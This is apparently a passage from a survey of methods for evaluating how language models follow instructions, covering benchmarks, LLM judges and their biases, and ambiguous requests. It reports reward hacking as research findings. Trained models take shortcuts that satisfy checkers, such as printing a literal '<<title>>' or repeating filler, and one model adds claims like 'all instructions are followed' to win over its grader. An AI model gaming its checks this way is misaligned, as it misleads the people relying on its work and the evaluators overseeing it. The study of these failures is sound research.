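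Language models supply the quality scores, which is the weak point in this evidence. The judge's instructions include depth and creativity among the criteria, and a longer response has more room for both. With CALIF, Qwen3-1.7B's responses were more than three times as long as with ordinary RLVR, so a judge biased toward length would have scored them higher.

Yoon and colleagues also had the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare pairs of responses directly. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same response both times. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons with ordinary RLVR, lost 222 and tied the rest. Using both orders corrects for any bias toward whichever response comes first, but not for a bias toward longer responses. The same model also gave the quality scores, so this comparison is not an independent check. It also leaves out the original models,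 so it cannot confirm that ordinary RLVR made them worse.

The results on three benchmarks with written criteria are more informative, because the grader must judge whether a response meets each requirement. Yoon and colleagues used nine measures from AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench in each of the five settings, giving 45 comparisons. CALIF improved on the original model in 40 of them, while ordinary RLVR did so in only 14.

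The ComplexBench results show the pattern expected from reward hacking. For Tülu, ordinary RLVR raised the format score from 51.43% to 55.35% but lowered the score for usefulness and factual accuracy from 58.89% to 49.99%. With CALIF, the two scores were 55.10% and 58.60%. A general bias against short responses would not easily explain why ordinary RLVR raised one score and lowered the other.

These results have limits too. Language models do much of the grading on these benchmarks, and the 45 comparisons overlap because they come from three models and three sets of prompts. The harm was also uneven, and when Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, ordinary RLVR raised the share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion from 41.13% to 44.61%.

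Some evidence of reward hacking comes from simple programs rather than a judge. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, wrote test prompts that invite particular shortcuts. In one, the model must write a blog post title in double angle brackets, "like <<title>>". A model can pass the checker by returning "<<title>>" itself, which a program can detect. Other programs check for dummy list entries, copied section markers and meaningless repetition such as "p p p". The researchers kept these prompts out of the training reward so that the model would not learn to avoid detection.

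When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained using only rule-based checkers, the share of test prompts on which it took a shortcut peaked at 65.7%. This method counts only the shortcuts the researchers thought of, but it leaves little doubt that the behaviour is real.

To discourage shortcuts, Guo and colleagues withheld the reward unless a language model judged that the response fulfilled the purpose of the request. They report that this reduced the rate of shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. Without this condition, the trained model scored 90.0% on IFEval despite a high rate of shortcuts, so the shortcuts could not be detected from the benchmark score.

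### Checking the answer as well as the instruction

*KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) avoids needing a judge by using tasks with a single correct answer. It takes multiple-choice questions from five existing benchmarks and adds 13 types of instruction for changing the answer, such as reversing its letters, adding one to it if it is a number, or listing only the wrong options in order.

In one question, the correct option is "desks" and the wrong one is "doors". The instruction is to print the correct option in alternating upper and lower case, starting with upper case. Only "DeSkS" passes, so a model cannot pass by obeying the format and ignoring the question. A program can work out the required response from the answer key.

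Wrong responses can also show whether a model chose the wrong option, broke the instruction, or did both. "DoOrS" applies the instruction correctly to the wrong option, so the program records a knowledge error. "desks" and "dEsKs" have the right option but break the instruction, and "doors" contains both mistakes. Murthy and colleagues could classify about 80% of errors this way without a judge, whereas a format checker does not separate the two causes of failure.

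The tested models had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o chose the right option 81% of the time when it only had to give the option's letter. Its score fell by four points when it had to print the option's text, and by an average of 29 points across the instructions that changed the answer or worked on the list of options. Llama-3.1-405B started at 83% and fell by 34 points. Some small models lost more than 80% of their original score.

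These drops don't show that instructions interfere with knowledge. GPT-4o's score of about 52% is what we would expect if it knows the answer 81% of the time, can carry out the change 64% of the time, and neither affects the other. Reversing text or changing its case is also awkward for models that process it in chunks of several letters.

Better evidence of interference comes from instructions that don't apply. For example, a model might be told to add one to the answer if it is a number, when the answer is a phrase about window insulation. The correct response is the phrase unchanged, yet scores fell by 5% to 20% across models of all sizes.

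KCIF marks a response wrong if it leaves out a full stop or corrects a typing error when copying an option. The instructions are clear enough that two computer scientists who tried 75 of them got 98.67% and 94.67% right. But few people want their answers in alternating case, and the models tested date from 2024.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* uses more natural constraints and newer models. The researchers kept only the mathematics, coding and question-answering problems that a model had already solved. They then turned features of its successful response, such as its length, keywords or method, into five constraints and gave the model the problem again with those constraints. The model had already solved the problem while meeting them, so neither lack of ability nor incompatible constraints can explain a new failure.

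Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the problems on average. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.9% on IFEval but solved only 50.8% of the coding problems it had solved before. In a separate test on mathematics with up to 16 required keywords, eight models met more than 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. A benchmark that checked only the keywords would have missed those failures.

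However, constraints do not cause all of the loss. In a control on the mathematics problems, the researchers made the request longer without changing its meaning. Six models then solved an average of 94.6% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 89.4% when the prompt included constraints. The loss from rewording is about half the size of the loss with constraints, although the paper calls it negligible. Some of the problems that a model solved the first time will be ones it solved partly by luck, and almost any change to the prompt can make it fail those.

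## Natural instructions graded by people and by language models

KCIF needs no judge because each of its questions has a single correct answer. Most requests have many acceptable answers, so a person or a model has to judge the response. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a conversation about hiking. The user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from the shortest average time to the longest. Each hike needs its own section, with the trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header, one to three brief paragraphs, and the time at the end in the form "Xhrs Xmins". The user also wants two trails from the previous turn replaced with new ones.

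The model's response covers eight hikes in the right order, with two paragraphs on each. The times are written correctly, and both trails have replacements. The headers are bold, but not italic or underlined.

### Three ways to grade the same response

One method is to have a person compare the response with another and choose the better one. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, do this without knowing which models wrote the responses. If a second response to the hiking request had perfect headers but vague, dull descriptions, many people would prefer the first. Their choice reflects whatever they notice, including things nobody would think to list as a requirement, but the vote does not record the reason.

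An LLM judge can make the same comparison, or give each response a score from 1 to 10. This costs far less than hiring people, so researchers can grade thousands of responses. But the judge's preferences may differ from people's, and a single overall score still doesn't show which requirements the response met.

A rubric makes the requirements explicit. The rubric for the hiking request has seven criteria, and the response met all but the one about headers. Depending on the scoring rule, the response either scores 86% or fails, and it might still have won the human comparison.

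A program could also check most of the seven criteria, though it would be hard to write one that checks whether the hikes are in the Ozarks. None of the criteria covers whether the times are accurate or the trails suit the user. He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that overlap with other abilities, such as factual accuracy. A person comparing two responses might well notice errors that the rubric's author didn't include, such as a 20-minute estimate for a ten-mile trail.

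Human and LLM graders add the most when a request is about the effect on a reader. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reprints a real request for the model to act as a yoga coach and point out three mistakes in a student's pose in a professional and encouraging way. A program can look for the words "spine", "arms" and "knees", but only a reader can tell whether the feedback is encouraging. Graders can also notice when a response neglects the request. After Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with checkers as the reward, the model met more of IFBench's constraints, but its pass rate on AdvancedIF's single-turn prompts fell from 18.1% to 12.4%.

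### AdvancedIF

Meta's AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts in three categories. The 402 single-turn prompts each contain at least six instructions on matters such as tone, format, length and things to avoid. The 736 "carried context" prompts test whether a model still follows instructions from earlier in a conversation. The remaining 507 test whether it follows instructions in the system prompt, where a developer tells the model how to behave before the user writes anything.

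Human experts, hired through the data company Surge, wrote all the prompts. For the carried-context prompts, they chatted with a model and then wrote the final instruction in response to its replies. Each expert also wrote the rubrics for their own prompts, with up to 20 criteria per rubric, which makes a rubric less likely to reflect a misreading of the prompt. Other people then reviewed the rubrics.

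He et al. kept a prompt only if the model's final response failed to follow the instructions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, and the prompts may be especially hard for models similar to the one used to select them.

OpenAI's o3-mini grades each response by marking every criterion as met or not met, and a response passes only if it meets them all. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed. Models that can reason before answering were set to do so.

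| Model | Single turn | Carried context | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.9 |

With minimal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell by 7.5 points and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 5.6, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

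Most of these models score lowest on system prompts, but those prompts also have the longest rubrics, which give a response more chances to fail. They average 9.8 criteria, compared with 7.4 for single-turn prompts and 6.1 for carried context. If GPT-5 missed criteria independently, its scores would imply that it met about 98% of criteria for single-turn prompts, 97% for system prompts and 95% for carried context. By that rough calculation, instructions from earlier in the conversation were the hardest for GPT-5 to follow.

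He and colleagues also checked LLM graders against experts, on a separate set of responses that the experts had marked criterion by criterion. They report agreement as an F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and is 1 for a perfect grader. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 and o3-mini 0.723. After training on expert verdicts, Llama reached 0.728. Newer graders do not necessarily agree more closely with people. *LIFT*, from October 2026, reports 0.73 for its judge, Gemma-4-31b, although the two papers' scores come from different tasks and are not strictly comparable.

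The researchers then trained Llama 4 Maverick further, using rubrics and the trained grader as the reward. Its AdvancedIF average rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, while its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%.

### Constraints in real requests

AdvancedIF's prompts are natural, but people wrote them for a test. Lior and colleagues instead used requests that people had already made. They took the first message from each of a million Chatbot Arena conversations, removed coding, toxic and non-English requests, and had a language model pick out requests with constraints. They kept the 10% the model was most certain about. The first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, contains 11,813 requests.

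A language model also split each request into separate constraints, 3.25 on average. Human annotators rated the splits for 100 requests between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and independence.

Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints in real requests into eight types. The two most common types concern content, specifically what to include or avoid and what to focus on. The others are editing, quality, length, format, persona, and style and tone. The mix is quite different in IFEval, where most constraints concern keywords, length and format.

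The types don't show how many constraints a program could check. A requirement to name the five divisions of women's bodybuilding counts as content, and a program can look for the five names. "Keep the literature review concise and academic" counts as length, but it gives no limit for a program to check. In the first seven sample requests in the paper's appendix, a program could check seven or eight of the 20 constraints, such as a poem's 16 lines, a 150-word limit or a ban on paraphrasing a supplied text. A test limited to checkable constraints would leave out more than half of what these seven users asked for. The researchers chose the samples to show variety, so these seven requests only illustrate the point.

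The sample also includes requests that few test designers would think of. Some depend on knowledge of Dungeons & Dragons spells or the syllabus of a particular exam. Some of the requests with the most constraints are attempts to trick the model into saying something it should not.

The best of 14 models met 65% of the constraints in a request on average, and every model did worse as the number of constraints grew. But the reliability of the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, is uncertain. Human annotators agreed with it on 15 of 20 responses, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. In a later version, Lior and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V3, the open model that agreed most with GPT-4o on 500 requests. That comparison doesn't measure agreement with people, and DeepSeek-V3 is also one of the models being tested.

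All the models did particularly badly on length. Lior and colleagues point out that the fault could lie with either the models or the judge, and *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to suspect the judge. It tested graders on pairs of responses, taken from the other benchmark called IFBench, in which one response broke a constraint. When the constraint concerned length, format or keywords, automatically written programs picked the better response 60.6% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B only 31.5%. When it concerned style or content, the programs were right 13.2% of the time and QwQ 48.1%. Using programs for the first group and QwQ for the second gave 58.1% overall, better than either alone. *LIFT* also divides grading this way.

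### How grading errors change a score

A judge that makes mistakes does more than add noise. Let p be the true share of responses that deserve to pass. Let s, the judge's sensitivity, be the share of good responses that it passes, and let t, its specificity, be the share of bad responses that it fails. The judge passes good responses at the rate ps and wrongly passes bad ones at the rate (1 − p)(1 − t), so on average the observed pass rate is

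observed rate = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct responses (s = 0.9) and fails 80% of incorrect ones (t = 0.8). A model with a true pass rate of 60% would then score 0.54 + 0.08 = 62%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 0.81 + 0.02 = 83%. The weaker model's score is two points too high and the stronger model's is seven points too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21. The judge's errors multiply every difference in true pass rate by s + t − 1, which is 0.7 here. Even a perfect model would score only 90%, so a benchmark can appear to leave room for improvement after a model has solved it.

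Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the error changes direction at a true rate of (1 − t) / (2 − s − t), which is about 67% for this judge. Below that point, the observed score is too high, and above it, too low. They also recommend a correction that dates from 1978, which comes from solving the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

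With the figures above, (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 gives back 60%.

Researchers need to know s and t to use the correction, so people have to grade some of the responses too. Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The uncorrected win rates were wrong for all six models. Correcting them with a tenth of the human votes removed most of the bias, but left 95% confidence intervals between 18 and 27 points wide.

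Lee and colleagues compared the corrected score with a simple average of the same number of human votes for seven judges. On Chatbot Arena, none of the judges was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the average, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where judging is easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

If s and t are the same for every model and add up to more than 1, the judge's errors shrink the differences between models' scores but don't change their ranking. This may be why LLM judges can reproduce human rankings despite many wrong verdicts. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2025) selected 1,024 challenging tasks from more than a million real conversations for *WildBench* and gave the judge a checklist for each one. One of their two measures correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings of top-ranking models on hard tasks.

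Rankings become unreliable when the judge's accuracy differs between models. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 70%, and the judge passes 90% of the good responses from each. If one model writes more fluently, the judge might catch only 70% of its bad responses, compared with 80% of the other's. The fluent model then scores 72% and the other 69%, entirely because of the judge's errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends against estimating s and t once and applying them to every model without a justification. It also notes that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one first.

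All-or-nothing scoring adds to the problem. If a grader recognizes a met criterion 98% of the time, a perfect response to a prompt with ten criteria passes only about 82% of the time (0.98^10). A response that misses one criterion, however, passes if the grader overlooks that failure. An AdvancedIF score of 78% could therefore differ somewhat from the true rate, and we can't calculate the difference from an F1 score alone because it does not give s and t separately.

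### How accurate graders are

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures, from a test of 22 judges on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. Some instructions came from real applications, and others from existing benchmarks or language models. If a constraint already had a checking program, the program determined whether a response met it. For the other constraints, two college students independently marked whether each was met, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

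Other annotators then did the same grading as the judges to provide a human baseline. The table gives separate F1 scores for recognizing constraints that a response met and constraints that it broke. The last column shows how well the grader ranked several responses to the same instruction. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the reference ranking, and 0 means no relation.

| Grader | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints broken | Ranking |
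|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

High F1 scores on met constraints are easy to achieve because about 75% of the constraints were met. A grader that approved everything would score roughly 0.85, about the same as Llama. The graders differ much more in how well they detect violations. Their weakness there corresponds to a low t in the formula, which raises the scores of the models they grade, especially weak ones.

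The human annotators also fell well short of perfect agreement. In the first round of marking, their Cohen's kappa was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wen and colleagues had already removed instructions with ambiguous constraints, which would have caused more disagreement. They also dropped more than a quarter of their pairs of better and worse responses because the people checking them did not all agree. People and model judges would probably both do worse on unfiltered requests.

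The judges did best on constraints about numbers and format. They had the most trouble, and fell furthest behind people, in judging style and whether a response fit a social situation. A program can't check these instructions, so the natural-language method is weakest where researchers most need it. Responses from stronger models were also harder to judge, which suggests that s and t do vary from model to model.

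Rubrics help language models grade responses. DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking score fell from 0.395 to 0.288 when it compared whole responses instead of marking each constraint. Reasoning before the verdict also helps. Without it, the score of GLM-4.6, another open model, fell from 0.422 to 0.284. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's score to 0.484. Wen et al. (2026) trained a special-purpose grader, IF-CRITIC, and report that it outperformed Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini at judging constraints.

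Some errors are systematic biases. A judge may favour the first response in a pair, which researchers can counter by showing it each pair in both orders. It may also favour longer responses. Lin and colleagues reduce this bias by turning a "slightly better" verdict into a tie when the winning response is longer by more than a set number of characters. This can also penalise a response that is longer because it contains something useful.

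A response's claims about itself can also sway a judge. Early in their training experiments, He and colleagues found that the model had started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the grader rewarded them. The researchers stopped this by adding one criterion against such remarks and another against incomplete responses.

An attractive response can mislead a judge. LLMBar, a test that Zeng and colleagues released in 2023, has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not, but may have a more engaging tone or some other superficial appeal. Wen and colleagues report that current judges score close to the maximum on LLMBar, but their own results show that judges can still be unreliable on longer instructions with several constraints.

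### Controlled experiments on natural instructions

Researchers can run controlled experiments in ordinary English by changing part of an instruction and keeping the rest, as Webson and Pavlick did with their misleading and irrelevant prompts.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) had human annotators mark the purpose of each part of the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, such as describing the input or the output, and then deleted different parts. Model performance dropped substantially only when they removed descriptions of the output, especially the list of permitted labels. An algorithm that searched for the shortest sufficient version of each definition could delete 60% of the tokens without lowering the score, and sometimes raised it.

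These deletions do not show that the models ignored most of what they read. Suppose a researcher removes "from shortest to longest" from the hiking request and the model still puts the short hikes first. The model may have inferred the order from the earlier conversation, or it may always list hikes that way. The phrase was unnecessary for this response, but the model may still have used it when it was there.

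A drop in the score can also have more than one cause. If the order of the hikes becomes random, the missing phrase carried information that the model needs, but a person who never saw the phrase would do no better. If a list of labels is removed, the model may judge correctly but answer "yes" where the grader expects "true", and the grader records an error. Deletions can also leave a prompt garbled or unlike anything in the model's training.

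Deletion experiments can therefore show which text a model needs, but not whether a model that fails has misunderstood the instruction or has understood it and made a mistake in carrying it out. Replacing the deleted words with irrelevant ones of the same length helps rule out an effect of prompt length, and accepting any sensible wording of a label removes the problem with the grader. A stronger test is to change the phrase so that the right answer changes too. If the request is changed to say "from longest to shortest" and the model reverses its list, it must be using those words. Weller and colleagues' change from a waterfall to a canyon works the same way.

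More recent experiments add instructions instead of deleting them. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* adds constraints to already solved problems, including some on style and structure, which a simple program could not check. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers can still measure how the constraints affect the solution without judging the style.

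*LIFT* has models write documents with several sections, each with its own constraints. The researchers kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more to the others. With each increase, GPT-5 nano's score on the fixed section fell by 5.5%, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The number of constraints on that section cannot explain the drop, because it did not change. The judge is also an unlikely cause, because it grades each constraint against that section's text alone. But adding constraints also lengthens the prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 nano's score fell because of the number of instructions or the amount of text.

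## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

Changing "from shortest to longest" to "from longest to shortest" makes a good test because both phrases are clear, but everyday instructions are often unclear. For example, a manager might write to an assistant, "Send the team a short summary of the meeting on Friday."

The instruction is broad because many different summaries would be acceptable, even on a single reading. It is vague because "short" has no clear boundary: 80 words is short and 3,000 is not, but people would disagree about 300. It is ambiguous because "on Friday" could specify which meeting to summarize or when to send the summary. It is underspecified if the manager wants the salary discussion left out but doesn't say so.

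A broad instruction has many acceptable responses. With a vague one, it is unclear whether some responses are acceptable. An ambiguous one has a different set of acceptable responses for each reading. When an instruction is underspecified, the manager would accept only some of the responses that fit its words.

A checker needs a single, precisely defined set of acceptable responses. A broad instruction can still define one, but in the other three cases the researcher has to settle something that the instruction leaves open. "Short" needs a word limit, and the salaries need a rule that the model never sees. For "on Friday", the researcher can choose one reading, accept either, or accept only responses that satisfy both. An assistant that summarizes Friday's meeting and sends the result on Monday passes on one reading and fails on the other. Mittal's checker involved a choice of this kind,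 since it applied "exactly 3" to the whole response instead of to the dog names.

Researchers use "ambiguous" and "incomplete" in different ways. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts expressions with two possible meanings as one type of underspecification. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates requests with several valid readings from requests that lack information the task requires. To interpret a result, readers therefore need to check what the researchers changed in the prompt.

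### A large language is not an imprecise instruction

ByT5 did much worse on regular expressions that match many strings than on those that match few. Finlayson and colleagues therefore hypothesize that models struggle with less precise instructions. They reason that an expression matching few strings leaves little room for interpretation, while a more general instruction can be carried out correctly in several ways.

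A regular expression that matches many strings is still exact. `(b|ab*a)*` has one meaning, which determines whether any given string matches. Someone asked to write a matching string would have many to choose from, but ByT5 had to answer "True" or "False" about a given string, and only one answer was right. The size of the expression's language is the number of strings for which the right answer is "True".

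Matching many strings does not by itself make an expression hard either. `(a|b)*` matches all 32,767 strings of up to 14 symbols, so a model that always answers "True" gets every one right. Finlayson and colleagues also offer an explanation that fits this case better. They suggest that languages containing about half of all strings are hard to approximate with simple patterns. They compare these languages to random logic problems, which become hard for models when about half of the problems have a solution.

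Comparing a language with its complement could distinguish the two explanations. A language of 100 strings has a complement of 32,667, and swapping an automaton's accepting and rejecting states makes it recognize the complement instead. The complement should be much harder if breadth causes the difficulty, but about equally hard if balance does. The comparison would need care, because the expression for the complement is often longer.

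The RegSet result supports only the narrower conclusion that ByT5 had more trouble with exact rules that many strings satisfy. An English version of the test could compare "approve every order whose number contains an even number of sevens" with a list of three order numbers to approve. Both instructions are precise, so a model's difficulty with the first would not show how it handles "short" or "on Friday".

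Finlayson and colleagues' measure of what they called ambiguity concerns how many parts of an expression a letter could belong to during matching. The string has only one right answer regardless of that number, so the measure's failure to predict difficulty is not evidence that models cope well with ambiguous instructions.

### Experiments with more than one reading

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used templates to create ambiguous labelling tasks. Each sentence had two features; "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. People and models saw one sentence labelled X and one labelled Y, then had to label a third. Either feature could explain the first two labels, so only the instruction could show which one mattered. One version of the instruction named the feature, and the other replaced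 it with the words "category withheld".

When the prompt specified the feature, people scored 100% on all but one of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. People and many of the models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, when the prompt left the feature out. A low score in that case doesn't indicate poor instruction following, because the prompt did not contain the information needed to do better.

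The one exception was when the hidden feature was whether the sentence contained a negation. People then scored 100% without being told, apparently because the word "not" stood out to all of them. People share expectations about what a speaker is likely to mean, so a human reader may understand an instruction even when the text leaves something out.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of ambiguities in ordinary sentences. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else. Linguistics students marked every label that fitted some reading and rewrote the ambiguous sentence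 once for each label.

When nine crowdworkers labelled the ambiguous pairs, their agreement was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 on the rewritten versions, so most of the disagreement had come from the sentences rather than from careless or idiosyncratic graders. Liu and colleagues note that benchmark builders systematically exclude ambiguous items. IF-RewardBench, for example, excludes ambiguous constraints. This makes grading more reliable but removes a common feature of real requests.

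AmbiEnt avoids that loss by storing a separate correct answer for each reading. In a test on 50 examples, GPT-4's rewrites and labels were judged correct 32% of the time, compared with about 90% for the dataset's. The GPT-4 result is from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models, but researchers can still use the method.

### When a requirement is missing

A model given an incomplete prompt can fall back on its usual behaviour, which may happen to be what the person wanted. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they rotated the selection so that every requirement was stated equally often. This let them compare results for each requirement when it was stated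 and when it was not, while keeping the number of stated requirements the same.

Leaving a requirement out of the instructions lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, at 70.7%, probably because developers train models to use widely preferred formats. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

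These defaults were less stable than stated requirements. When a developer updated a model, performance dropped by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between May and August 2024, for example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. A test with incomplete prompts therefore partly measures whether a model's defaults match the researcher's preferences, and the score can change even if the model's ability to follow instructions doesn't.

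Models met fewer of the stated requirements as the list grew, so stating every requirement is only a partial solution. Another option is for the model to respond with a clarifying question.

### Do models ask for clarification?

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made requests for clarification even rarer.

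Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognize ambiguous questions but don't show it. The evidence that they recognize ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because most of the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would get all the ambiguous ones right. The prompt in the other condition told models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

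*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses 500 bug reports, each with tests that show whether a repair works. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each report with much of the detail removed, and the full reports served as a control. Coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands) received either version at random and could question a simulated user who had the full report. The table shows how often each model asked questions when the prompt stressed that doing so was critical to success. Accuracy is the share of reports for which the model correctly chose whether to ask.

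| Model | Asked, complete report (%) | Asked, shortened report (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36 | 90 | 76 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6 | 34 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 94 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4 | 6 | 51 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Llama asked about almost every report and Qwen asked about none, but both performed at about chance level. Llama would have looked like the best model if the test had contained only shortened reports. With a neutral prompt, even Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the shortened reports.

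In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. This raised the number of successful repairs by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports. Some of the gain may come from the simulated user revealing which files needed changing, since the original report did not always include this. That can't explain much of Claude Sonnet 4's gain, because it obtained file locations for only 12% of the reports.

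More recent agents still ask too rarely. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version is complete, and the others make the goal, the context or the restrictions on the agent unclear or absent. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and obeyed all the original restrictions. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so *AM-Bench* estimated the effect of an answer by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version.

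| Version | Finished (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal unclear | 25.9 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context unclear | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions unclear | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The last row shows a zero because every finished run broke a restriction that the agents had not been told about, even though they finished the task as often as with complete instructions. How far this counts against the agents depends on the restriction. A careful person might keep away from a file of passwords without being told, but could not guess an arbitrary rule about which files to use. The estimate in the last column barely rises because agents seldom asked about restrictions when nothing in the prompt suggested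 that there were any.

The rows for unclear goals combine several properties of the Friday message. In one task, the researchers replaced a request to count the lines in a file with one for a suitable summary. Many summaries would satisfy the new request as written, but the checker still required the line count, so an agent could follow the instruction and still fail.

Scores on complete instructions were also a poor guide to scores on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks, but came fourth and fifth of the five models on the incomplete ones. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs on incomplete tasks with one harness, compared with about 10% with the other three. Researchers who tested only one harness could easily mistake its effect for a property of the model.

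### The same requirement in different words

Even a complete, unambiguous instruction can be worded in many ways. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, turned each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten related prompts. Some only reword the request, so the same checker applies. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words on how to sleep well becomes a request for a blog-style article of at least 400 words on the best strategies for sleeping well. Other prompts add a compatible constraint that the checker ignores, or change the task or the original constraint, for example to "around 450 words".

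A model gets credit for a group only if it passes every prompt in it. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval but 78.4% on the groups of ten, and the small model Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. These drops reflect all three kinds of change together. GPT-5 scored 90.4% on groups of four prompts that differed only in wording, 86.5% when the prompts had added constraints, and 88.7% when the task or constraint changed.

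Some of this drop would occur even if wording made no difference. If a model passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass every prompt in 84.6% of groups of four and 65.8% of groups of ten. GPT-5 scored higher than this because it tended to pass or fail the prompts in a group together. Isolating the effect of wording requires a comparison with repeated runs of the same prompt. For example, if GPT-5 passed all four runs of the original prompt 93% of the time, rewording would account for only about three points of the drop.

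With that control, rewording tests can show whether a model's success depends on a particular phrase, which a single score can't show. This matters when developers may have trained on the benchmark's usual wording. The tests can also help explain failures, because a model that reliably passes with one wording and fails with another can evidently meet the requirement.

In an earlier trial with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. Any response within the first limit is also within the second, so the new request is no harder. Some of these changes in outcome may be chance variation between runs, but a single score would not show them either way.

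The group score also changes rankings. Among 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th on IFEval to 7th on the groups of ten. Its lead over the next model was 0.4 points, or about two groups, so the exact position means little.

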